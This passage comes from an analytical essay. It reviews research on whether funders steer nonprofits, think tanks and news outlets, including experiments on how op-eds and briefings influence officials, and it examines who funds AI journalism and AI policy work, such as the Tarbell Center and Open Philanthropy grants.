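They dealt with selection by comparing each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. A drug company may always give to medical charities, and both may always comment on medical rules, but that stays the same from year to year. The researchers asked whether the two were more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a grant or the year after it than at other times. On average, 0.175% of all possible pairs did so in a given year. A recent grant went with a rise of 0.133 percentage points:

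0.133 / 0.175 = 76%

They then measured how similar the comments were, with the same kind of analysis that Farrell used. The 95% ranges in the table follow from their published standard errors.

| Outcome | Difference after a recent grant | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Both comment on the same rule, same pair over time | 76% more likely | 33% to 119% |
| The same, allowing for how active each organisation was that year | 46% more likely | 5% to 86% |
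| Similarity of the two comments, across different pairs | 0.047 standard deviations | 0.016 to 0.078 |
| Similarity, same pair over time | 0.061 | −0.008 to 0.130 |
| Similarity, among like organisations writing to the same agency | 0.032 | −0.007 to 0.071 |
| Similarity of the agency's discussion to the company's comment | 0.156 | 0.056 to 0.256 |

The evidence that grants are associated with more commenting is much stronger than the evidence that they change what nonprofits say. A rise of 0.061 standard deviations would move a pair of comments from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd percentile. The ranges for both comparisons designed to rule out selection include zero, although the estimates grew slightly when the researchers adjusted for each organisation's usual style.

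Similar words might also carry opposite messages, so the researchers compared the tone of the comments by counting negative words. They found that grants made no consistent difference to how closely a grantee's tone matched its donor's. They took this as a sign that companies were not funding their opponents, but it also means the test gave no consistent evidence that grantees moved towards their donors' tone.

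Timing supports the idea that the money mattered. In the strictest comparison, a company's earlier grants to a nonprofit predicted that the two would comment on the same rule, but grants made after the comment period did not. If shared interests alone explained the pattern, later grants should have predicted it too, unless the shared interest arose just before the grant. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledged that this could happen if a company watched for moments when a nonprofit agreed with it and paid then.

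The study measured agencies' responses using the discussion published with each final rule, in which the agency explains how it dealt with the comments. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, this discussion was more similar to the company's comment than to other companies' comments. In these cases, agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often. Across all agencies, the effect on citations was much smaller and not always distinguishable from zero.

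Spending on lobbyists did not explain these results, though the researchers could measure lobbying only by agency and not by rule. The discussion is also separate from the rule itself, and an agency can discuss an argument at length and then reject it. The results are therefore evidence that agencies took up arguments, or perhaps only that they paid attention to them.

Bertrand and colleagues claimed in the abstract of their 2018 working paper that companies use grants "to induce" nonprofits to make favourable comments. In the published article, they call the evidence circumstantial and offer two possible explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or the grants may pay for staff time at organisations that already agreed with the companies.

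Two further findings limit what the study implies for think tanks. Research and policy groups commented more than other nonprofits, but grants seemed to change their commenting less. That result was marginally significant at best. Most corporate giving also probably has no political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated, though that is still 2.5 times what corporate political action committees give each year.

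### Interviews about nuclear weapons research

Text analysis can't detect articles that were never written, so for *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) asked people in the field. They first checked who funded 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks, chosen from an international ranking. They concluded that effectively all of them accepted money from companies that help to build nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on those weapons for their security.

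That finding is less striking than it sounds because the definition covers 39 governments, including every NATO member, so even a grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts. Practically all of the think tanks take such money, which leaves no comparison group.

The interviews are more informative. In 2020 and 2021 the researchers spoke to nine current or former think-tank analysts and four grant managers, two of whom had worked for governments, one for a weapons company and one for a foundation. They found three ways funding affected the work.

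Direct censorship was relatively rare. One senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and, by the researcher's account, blamed pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that closed when a government withdrew its funding, and believed the government was punishing it for critical work on nuclear deterrence.

Self-censorship was far more common, and all but one or two of the analysts admitted to it. Most often they avoided topics, though some also softened their language or conclusions. When asked whether they had ever avoided a subject because donors or managers would dislike it, one analyst replied "all the time". Another, who studied disarmament in a nuclear-armed country, avoided the most controversial questions.

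The grant managers' answers suggest that this caution had some basis. A former manager at a foreign ministry described the main deterrent as "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". The weapons company's manager hoped grants would make recipients hesitate to contradict the company, and had little interest in the research itself.

Egeland and Pelopidas thought the third mechanism, which they called "perspective filtering", mattered most. Funders decide which subjects and which people get money, so some views become prominent without anyone changing their mind. One former analyst believed think tanks would happily argue for disarmament if somebody paid them to, but hardly anybody did. Donors also affect which views are prominent when they leave a field. The Wilson Center reports that the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations stopped funding nuclear security work as early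 as the 1990s because they saw few chances to change policy, which left analysts more dependent on the remaining donors.

Thirteen interviews can show that something happens but not how often. The researchers found some interviewees through the recommendations of others, which may have brought in too many dissatisfied analysts, and they did not claim the group was representative. They also had their own position on funding, since their research programme refuses money from organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons. Still, four of the thirteen had handed out the money and had little reason to exaggerate its influence.

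The interviewees disagreed about what protects a writer's independence. One thought that having many donors increased freedom, while another said it limited every report to what no donor would mind. A third worked at an organization with very close ties to its main funder but felt fairly secure, because the funder could not easily withdraw the money. If that is typical, the length of a grant may matter more than the donor's opinions.

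### Whether funders only support people who already agreed

Funders can reasonably reply that they look for people whose work they value and help them do more of it, and that a grant corrupts a like-minded writer no more than a subscription does.

Some of the records that Bertrand and colleagues gathered from leaks, lawsuits and journalism support the reply. The oil company Mobil's foundation wrote down what it expected from its grants for 1994. It recommended $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda partly because a scientist's findings there were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". The foundation was selecting a scientist whose results it already liked.

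Other cases are hard to explain that way because the recipients had previously expressed a different view in public. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but described the evidence as "unclear" after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million. Save the Children stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, having received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. In Cleveland, a pastor who had expressed concerns about an electricity company's plan signed a letter supporting it in 2016, the year the company's foundation gave his church $100,000.

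These cases became public because they looked bad, so they are weak evidence about ordinary grants. Some of the people who collected them also have funders. According to Chicago Booth, the Energy and Policy Institute, which reported the Cleveland case, gets its money from charities that support action on climate change. The institute's reasoning about funding applies to its own work too, so it might not have investigated a solar company as closely.

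The coal company Peabody shows how selection can turn into steering. It had often given money to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, but stopped after the branch criticised fossil fuels to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the NAACP, the company explained, "We only give money to our friends." Peabody could call this selection, since it was declining to fund people who disagreed with it. But any other branch that heard the story would have learned that it could lose funding by criticising fossil fuels.

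*Foundations of climate change denial* describes fossil-fuel companies and other businesses as launching the organised campaign against climate science, with the conservative movement joining quickly. That speed suggests that conservatives needed little persuading. Even so, the companies' money came first, and some of the organisations might not have taken up the subject without it.

Even if every funded writer is sincere, the money can change what officials hear. Suppose 100 nonprofits care about a draft rule, with 50 on each side, but only ten on each side can afford to comment. A company then gives grants that let 20 more on its side comment. The agency receives 30 comments for the company's position and ten against it, although opinion among the nonprofits is still evenly divided. An agency that doesn't know about the grants will misjudge the balance of independent opinion.

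So the funders' reply defends the writers' honesty well, but it does little to show that the money has no effect. It also fits the results in *Hall of Mirrors* fairly well, since grants were much more clearly associated with whether nonprofits commented than with what they said.

### Applying the results to AI

None of these studies covers organisations that write about AI, and the funders they examined were mostly companies and governments protecting existing interests. A foundation that worries about humans losing control of AI may behave differently. It has no product to defend, but it may hold its view more firmly than a company does, and its grantees have as much reason to want the next grant as those of other funders.

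Researchers could use the same methods to study AI policy, because federal agencies have asked for public comments on AI and many grants are public. They could check whether an organisation's comments move towards its funder's position after a grant. The comparison would be stronger if funders released the names of applicants who narrowly missed out. If those applicants wrote the same things as the winners but less often, the funder would have been enabling people who already agreed with it. If only the winners' positions changed, the funder's choice of whom to fund would be a poor explanation for the change.

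Self-censorship would be harder to detect, because it leaves omissions rather than edits. Even if editorial-independence rules at AI newsroom fellowships forbid donors to give instructions, reporters can still guess what the donors would like. Anonymous interviews with people who no longer depend on the funder would help, especially if interviewees could share proposals they had abandoned and drafts they had toned down.

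## Randomised experiments on publications and policymakers

The studies of judges and cable television relied on accidents of timing, and steering was hard to separate from selection in the studies of funded writing. Researchers running a randomised experiment use chance to decide who receives a message. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike in party, interest in the subject and everything else, so the message probably caused any later difference between them. These experiments are usually less realistic, because few editors will let a researcher decide what they print and few officials will fill in a questionnaire after reading a magazine.

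### Emails about AI to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the question. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar for legislators that the researchers hosted that December.

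Each of the six emails paired one of three kinds of content with one of two frames. Some offices received a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, or an account of growing competition between the United States and China. Others received more neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, some emails stressed technological competition and others stressed ethics, which is close to the present-harms frame. Schiff and Schiff did not test the loss-of-control frame.

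They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link for more information, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information and 34% higher among those that received a narrative. These are relative increases, so if 10% of control offices had engaged (a hypothetical figure), the other two rates would be 12.8% and 13.4%.

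Schiff and Schiff had expected that legislators might rely on expertise for such a technical subject, but found that narratives did just as well. They also reported that the two frames produced equal engagement, regardless of party. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either narratives or expert information. With the invented rates above and the offices divided equally, each kind of content would have gone to about 2,430 offices, and the gap between narratives and expert information would be 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −1.3 to +2.5.

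The comparison with the control group is also hard to interpret, because offices in that group could click through to an organisation's website, while the others could click on a story or a fact sheet about AI. The 28% and 34% may partly reflect a preference for any concrete material over a think tank's description of itself.

The main limitation is that the researchers measured engagement, not belief. An aide may click on a link out of curiosity or because the legislator disagrees with the email, and a legislator can attend a webinar without changing their opinions. The experiment therefore tests only readership, which is one step between funding and policy decisions.

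The emails went out about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were significantly more likely to engage, which fits the idea that publications reach readers most easily while an issue is unfamiliar, so an identical email would probably attract less interest now. Differences between the parties may also have changed, and *How new issues become polarized*, a later survey of 129 state legislators, examined them. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, so those that most needed outside information were harder to reach.

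Pugel, Long and colleagues, in *Profiles of policymaker engagement with scientific communication*, noted that there was little recent evidence on what legislators do with their email, and even less on email about science. Work at Penn State on substance use found somewhat stronger support for using stories than Schiff and Schiff did. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, writes that stories may help a researcher's email stand out. But people have personal experience of addiction to write about, and in 2021 few legislators would have had an equally familiar story about AI.

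### Randomising what news outlets publish

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded editors to let them decide when articles appeared. It took them nearly five years to recruit 48 mostly small outlets and win their trust, and 33 of these joined the main experiment.

For each trial, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. Between two and five outlets volunteered to cover it together, agreed on a specific subject and prepared their articles. The researchers then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose which week the articles would run. In the other week, the outlets published as usual.

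They compared weeks rather than people because anyone in the country could read the articles or hear about them. This design can detect an effect that reaches everyone at once, which the Fox News study could not. The drawback is that each observation requires a long negotiation with several newsrooms.

In the weeks when the articles ran, Americans wrote more Twitter posts about the whole policy area, not only the articles' own subject. The increase came to 62.7% of a day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. The percentage is easy to misread, because it divides a week of extra posts by one day of ordinary ones. The two figures imply a normal day of

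13,166 / 0.627 ≈ 21,000 posts

and so a normal week of about 147,000. Measured against the week, the increase was about 9%.

That is still a large effect for an average of three small outlets, and it was similar among Republicans and Democrats, men and women, and people with many or few followers. The researchers excluded breaking news, so the effect can't be due to a dramatic event that the outlets happened to report first. This is good evidence that small publications can affect which issues the public discusses.

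The experiment also resembles patronage. An industry association that some of the outlets belonged to received funding to offer participants small payments, and some of that funding went to the research team. The payments enabled work the journalists were willing to do, since each outlet volunteered for its subjects and could withdraw before the researchers assigned the dates. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when a patron pushes a newsroom towards a subject it would rather ignore.

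The researchers counted what the public wrote, so any effect on officials has to be inferred. Schiff's Twitter study makes an effect on lawmakers' attention to AI plausible, but an effect on how they frame it much less so. A funder who tried to influence lawmakers through public discussion might prompt a hearing on AI but have little say over what the witnesses discussed.

### Op-eds and whether persuasion lasts

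The best experimental evidence here that reading changes opinions comes from a study of newspaper op-eds, which are opinion articles by outside writers. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave unaltered op-eds to two groups and then asked for their views on several policies. One group was workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The other was a sample of "elites", defined broadly to include lawmakers, congressional staff, journalists, economists and lawyers.

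Several sample sizes in the article were slightly wrong, and *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives corrected figures.

| | Mechanical Turk workers | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 3,571 | 2,181 |
| Op-eds tested | 5 | 4 |
| Average effect on the op-ed's own issue | 0.52 standard deviations | 0.28 standard deviations |
| Last follow-up | 30 days | 10 days |
| People who answered it | 2,451 | 1,358 |

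An effect of 0.28 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 61st, and an effect of 0.52 would move them to about the 70th. These are large changes for a single article. Three of the four op-eds, all but the one about veterans, had a clear effect on the elites. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved in the same direction by similar amounts. Opinions on other issues hardly changed, which suggests that people responded to the arguments and had not simply become more agreeable.

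About half of the op-eds' effect had faded after ten days, but the rest remained at 30 days, according to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), a Yale University news release. If the effect on elites faded at the same rate, it would start at 0.28 and settle at around 0.14. Nobody followed the elites beyond ten days. An average across lawyers, economists and congressional staff also can't show how the lawmakers among them reacted.

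The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, paid the survey participants and employed two of the three authors. It had reason to hope that op-eds work, since its scholars published 944 of them in 2015. But it agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found, and they registered most of their analyses beforehand, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results.

According to the Yale release, changing one mind costs between 50 cents and $3. That estimate divides the cost of an op-ed among everyone likely to read it, which suits a campaign aimed at the public. A funder who wants to persuade officials has a much smaller audience. Coppock and colleagues learned from informal inquiries that public relations firms charge between $5,000 and $25,000 to write and place an op-ed. If 200 congressional aides read it and 5% changed their minds, persuading each of those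 ten aides would cost between $500 and $2,500.

The larger problem is that people in these surveys read an article because they were asked to. Coppock and colleagues described two earlier experiments in which people received newspapers or articles in ordinary life, and the effects were much weaker. In the first, Gerber and colleagues sent Virginia residents either The Washington Post, which leans left, or The Washington Times, which leans right, and compared them with residents who received neither. This is close to giving away a subsidised magazine. The papers made little difference to what people knew, what they thought about political events or whether they voted. Both papers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor, so their slant does not explain the change.

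In the other experiment, Jerit and colleagues tested newspaper stories both in a laboratory and in the field. The stories changed some attitudes considerably in the laboratory. In the field, only one of 17 measures showed a significant effect. With 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one:

17 × 0.05 = 0.85

Stories may also have persuaded their readers in the field, if most recipients never opened the paper. Suppose that an article changes the position of 10% of the officials who read it. If everyone in the treated group reads it, researchers need about 390 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only one recipient in 20 reads it, the average change across the group falls to 0.5 percentage points, and researchers need about 157,000 officials in each group. The United States has only about 7,300 state legislative offices. A well-run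 experiment on a free magazine for legislators could therefore detect no effect even if the magazine persuaded its few readers.

### Officials who receive research

Officials are more likely to pay attention to evidence when a person presents it to them. Two experiments tested the effect of such presentations on officials' decisions or positions.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors could pay for the results of studies that evaluated public programmes. They were willing to pay something, and they changed their beliefs after reading the results. They valued larger studies more than smaller ones. On average, they valued studies from rich and poor countries equally, although a result from a poorer country might apply better to a Brazilian town.

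In another experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap and effective way to collect more of the tax people owe. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. It is the clearest experimental evidence here that giving officials information can change what a government does.

Hjort and colleagues concluded that a lack of information may help explain why governments fail to adopt effective policies. But reminder letters are a favourable case, because they cost little, bring in money the mayor can spend and have no organised opponents. Stigler would have expected mayors to adopt the letters as soon as they heard of them, and Rodrik would have called them an option politicians had not known about. A law requiring AI companies to test their models before release costs powerful firms money, so a legislator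 who learns that testing works still has a reason to hesitate.

In the second experiment, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and briefed members on real bills. He explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four of the bills, picked at random. That gave him roughly 300 cases in which a legislator had been briefed on a bill and 900 in which the legislator had not. Because every legislator was in both groups, differences in party or intelligence could not explain the result.

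Zelizer found that briefings helped legislators take positions on bills. He was working for a caucus inside the legislature, so members had reason to trust him and make time for a meeting. But experiments in which lobbyists supplied the expertise have not shown that expertise alone reliably changes what legislators do.

Even attentive officials may weigh evidence badly. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers, practitioners and researchers, many of whom they met at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked participants what effect they expected a programme to have, showed them research results and asked again. They could then compare the revised answers with those of an ideal reader who weights each piece of evidence by its precision.

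A made-up example shows what that ideal involves. An official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 points, with a standard error of 2. A study then finds a 6-point rise. If the study's standard error is also 2, the official's belief and the study deserve equal weight, and the new estimate should be

(2 + 6) / 2 = 4 points

If the study is less precise, with a standard error of 4, it deserves only a fifth of the weight:

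0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 points

Vivalt and Coville found that people did not adjust enough for precision, so an official might move to around 4 points in both cases. They also found that people changed their beliefs more after good news about a programme than after bad news.

The mayors in Hjort's study did care about sample size when they chose which studies to buy, so officials may recognise a better study and still give its quality too little weight afterwards. A patron could exploit this, since a confident article based on a small study may persuade officials almost as well as one based on a large study. The preference for good news has less clear implications for AI, because a warning about disaster is unwelcome, but a report that a safety test works would be good news about a policy.

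### Whether the source's name matters

Officials also judge research by who wrote it. Carey Doberstein measured this in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), an experiment with policy analysts in Canadian provincial government. He asked them to rate the credibility of research from academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. For some analysts, he switched the authors' names at random and left the content the same, so a think tank's work might appear under an academic's name.

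The analysts found research considerably more credible when they believed academics had written it. They rated work attributed to a think tank or an advocacy group lower, regardless of its content. This directly measures a disadvantage that most subsidised publications on AI share, because few are academic journals. It also suggests why patrons pay for research posts at universities.

The handicap may reduce credibility more than influence. Kingdon's interviewees mentioned interest groups more often than academics, although few people regard interest groups as neutral. An analyst may consider an advocacy report biased and still use a number or a proposal from it, particularly if the report arrives in the week that a minister asks for options.

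Doberstein changed the author's name but did not disclose the work's funder to the analysts. A reader who learns that an AI safety donor pays a newspaper reporter's salary may react more strongly than one who sees a think tank's logo, or may not care. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that attacks on the funding of AI reporting could reduce its influence, but does not show by how much. Schiff and Schiff's experiment did not test the effect of the source, because every email came from the same think tank.

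### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns

Some critics of the loss-of-control frame believe talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and other harms people already suffer. If they are right, a funder who pays for articles about catastrophe could push those harms off the agenda without arguing against action on them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 members of the public. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more than extinction did.

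This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about government, where time is limited. If a committee can hold only ten hearings on AI a year and raises the number on loss of control from two to five, it has to drop three others, even if its members are as worried about discrimination as before. The experiment also measured only reactions to a few headlines. Years of coverage with one emphasis might affect what people think of first when they hear about AI, although nothing in the results suggests this.

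Newer work on the public tested economic arguments about AI rather than arguments about extinction. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper not yet peer reviewed, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They gave some respondents an invented political statement about AI and automation. One version promised growth and new jobs, another warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and a balanced version included both.

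Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement, which gave the cases for and against AI, raised it by 4.0 points, about 60% of the pessimistic statement's effect. The policies promised in the balanced statement also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding opposing arguments. Still, the result suggests that a warning can increase support for intervention even when readers also see the case for AI.

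Reading about AI did not make people more likely to act. The optimistic and balanced statements each made them about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. Around 43% of all participants said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. A funder who measured success by readers' stated intentions would have overestimated the share who signed by a factor of about fourteen.

The statements also moved people who initially disagreed with them more than those who already agreed. If legislators react the same way, a publication could have more effect by reaching its opponents than its supporters. But survey respondents have no party leader to answer to, and Battiston and colleagues did not include officials in their study.

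### How closely the experiments match the question

An ideal experiment would give real officials a real publication, follow them until they faced a relevant decision, and also let people with opposing views try to influence them.

| Study | Real officials? | Real publication? | Length of follow-up | Opposing messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Yes, or their staff | Emails with stories and fact sheets | Weeks, to the webinar | None supplied |
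| King, Schneer and White | No | Yes | One week | Yes, in other media |
| Coppock and colleagues | A few, among the elites | Yes, but read on request | 10 days for elites, 30 for the public | None supplied |
| Hjort and colleagues | Yes | No, research findings | Long enough to record adoption | None supplied |
| Zelizer | Yes | No, briefings in person | Long enough to record positions on bills | Yes, in ordinary legislative debate |
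| Vivalt and Coville | Some | No, research results | None | No |
| Doberstein | Yes, civil servants | Research with authors' names switched | None | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | Headlines only | None | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | No | No, invented statements | Same survey, plus petition signatures | Yes, in the balanced version |

No study does well in every column. The studies that measured outcomes closest to a policy decision tested interventions least like a magazine. Hjort and Zelizer both arranged for someone to deliver the information to officials who had agreed to listen. The experiments with real publications mostly measured effects on the public rather than on policymakers.

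The last column matters more for AI than for taxpayer letters. Brazilian mayors did not hear from an industry that lost money when towns sent reminders, but a legislator who reads that AI systems need safety tests will soon hear from the companies that would have to run them. If each side's articles move readers equally in opposite directions, both can be persuasive in an experiment but cancel out in a legislature. A patron might then have to keep paying to prevent the other side from winning officials over, and a study comparing officials' views before and after the funding would find no change.

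## Grant records and the dispute over who pays for AI coverage

Rival funders already compete for attention in the debate about AI. Grant records contain more information about the funders who worry about AI safety than about AI companies, because foundations often publish their grants and companies rarely itemise what they spend on persuasion. The records are especially detailed for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the nonprofit that paid the NBC News reporter who wrote about OpenAI's subpoenas.

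### Who pays for the Tarbell Center

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in an AI safety grants database drawn from public sources, puts the centre's income from 2022 to 2026 at $25,993,457.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | Under 1% |
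| Seven individuals and couples | $39,193 | Under 1% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which is also the Future of Life Institute's main concern.

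In September 2026, the Tarbell Center returned $28,650 that it had raised through the site Manifund. It did so because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former cryptocurrency executive who had pleaded guilty to fraud. Six of the small gifts in the database add up to exactly $28,650, so the database's total still includes the money that Tarbell gave back.

Coefficient's first grant is listed in two amounts. Open Philanthropy announced $575,000 for the fellowship in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, which copies a later version of the funder's entry, gives $999,000 and notes that the funder updated the amount in February 2025. Both figures refer to the same grant, so adding them would count $575,000 twice.

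The database also leaves out some donors. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, from the hostile newsletter Amuse on X, reports that Tarbell names Longview Philanthropy among its donors of $1 million or more. Unless the database records Longview's money under another name, Tarbell has received at least $27 million, and Coefficient's share is closer to 86%.

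Coefficient gave $16.8 million of its $23.1 million in a single grant in February 2026, according to the same newsletter. The grant came two months after the dispute over the NBC story became public, so the criticism evidently did not deter the funder. Tarbell depends heavily on one donor, but already having several years of funding may leave it freer than small annual grants would.

Critics stress that Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Tarbell refuses donations from the leading AI companies, but the newsletter Amuse on X points out that this rule does not cover people who own shares in them. It also notes that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit in 2025. The investments give donors a possible financial interest in hostile coverage of Anthropic's rivals. But that interest can't explain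 why Open Philanthropy began spending on AI policy, because it was already spending heavily in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed.

### What the money buys

The Tarbell Center's main programme is a 12-month fellowship for reporters, who usually spend nine months of it in a newsroom. In 2025 it offered stipends of up to $70,000, and by then it had arranged 25 placements at outlets including Bloomberg, The Guardian and Time. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, by the Washington Examiner's count, and Tarbell announced another 21 in September 2026.

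The Tarbell Center also pays for individual stories. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 and six preferred subjects, including AI companies' conduct, AI policy, the military, jobs and China. In an earlier appeal, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, the center asked for reporting on "current & future harms" from the most advanced models and on lobbying by AI companies.

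Lists like these affect which subjects reporters cover, even if Tarbell never edits a draft. Not all of these subjects favour the loss-of-control frame. Stories about lost jobs fit the present-harms frame, and stories about Chinese AI could easily strengthen the competition frame, which some politicians use to argue against safety rules.

Transformer, the Tarbell Center's own newsletter, is the part of its work aimed most directly at officials. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, previously worked at The Economist. The centre wants Transformer to become the definitive source of news about transformative AI "for key decision-makers" in government and industry. The newsletter had about 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, and the centre hoped to reach more than 40,000.

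In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund whole newsrooms and programmes. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that Tarbell aimed to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants were $250,000 to an investigative team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 to Machine Gods, a new AI show made in partnership with NPR. Together, the two grants exceeded the $500,000 that Tarbell had planned to spend on a pilot programme that year.

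It is harder to know how much of this journalism would have existed without Tarbell. The Washington Examiner noted that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. So the grant plausibly kept an AI reporter in a newsroom that would not otherwise have hired one. But AI is one of the biggest news stories, and an editor with a shrinking budget might have moved a reporter from another beat to cover it.

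Even sympathetic reviewers have disagreed about this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and reviews charities, wondered whether people who want to cover AI "even need fellowships", according to Manifund. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 donation, wrote that Tarbell reporters who interviewed him made fewer factual errors and asked more critical questions than their more senior colleagues. Accuracy matters to readers whatever they think of the donors, but Hobbhahn dealt only with reporters who had contacted him, and he wanted others to give money.

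Tarbell reports that 42% of its full-time fellows have moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. This would be good evidence that the fellowship has an effect if few similar applicants without one had found such jobs, but Tarbell gives no figure for those applicants.

### Magazines, think tanks and congressional staff

Open Philanthropy also funded magazines, including Asterisk, a quarterly that launched in 2022 and covers AI among many other subjects. In June 2025 it gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left magazine, for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The Washington Examiner pointed out that The Argument later published an article in favour of letting people sue AI companies and a positive review of a book about AI and extinction. The grant was for other subjects, so these articles are weak evidence that it steered coverage. They fit better with selection,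 since a funder may choose a magazine whose editors share its outlook on several issues.

Think tanks have received much larger sums. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a repost from the website ZeroHedge, reports that Open Philanthropy launched Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with $55 million in 2019 and later added $38.9 million. That is more than three times Tarbell's entire recorded income. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, an older think tank that does much of its work for the government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

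Amuse on X reports grants totalling $21.5 million to the Institute for Progress and $34.2 million to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both of which work on AI policy in Washington. The grants went to whole organisations, some of which also work on other subjects, so adding them up would overstate how much the funder spent on arguing for AI safety.

If the funder puts its money where it expects influence, it seems to expect more from analysts who brief officials than from reporters who write for the public. That would fit Kingdon's interviews. But the difference in funding could also reflect costs, because a research centre has many more salaries to pay than a newsletter.

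The Horizon Institute for Public Service, another nonprofit, places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. As Tani later recalled, Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon, which had funded fellows who worked on AI for Senate Democrats. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan.

These fellows depend much less on lawmakers reading their work, because a fellow in a Senate office may brief the senator or help draft a letter. The report showed that people paid by one donor network worked close to lawmakers while Congress was considering AI rules, but it could not show that the lawmakers would have said anything different with other staff. Offices decide whether to take a fellow, and an office already worried about AI would have had more reason to want an expert on it.

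Later in 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped fund another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A congressional office could therefore have received free help from either group, and a study that counted only Horizon fellows would miss those funded by AI companies.

### Spending by AI companies and their allies

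The largest known opposing effort is Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours a single national approach to AI over separate state laws. Super PACs are political committees that may raise unlimited sums to support or attack candidates as long as they do not coordinate with those candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Those initial commitments were about four times Tarbell's recorded income over five years.

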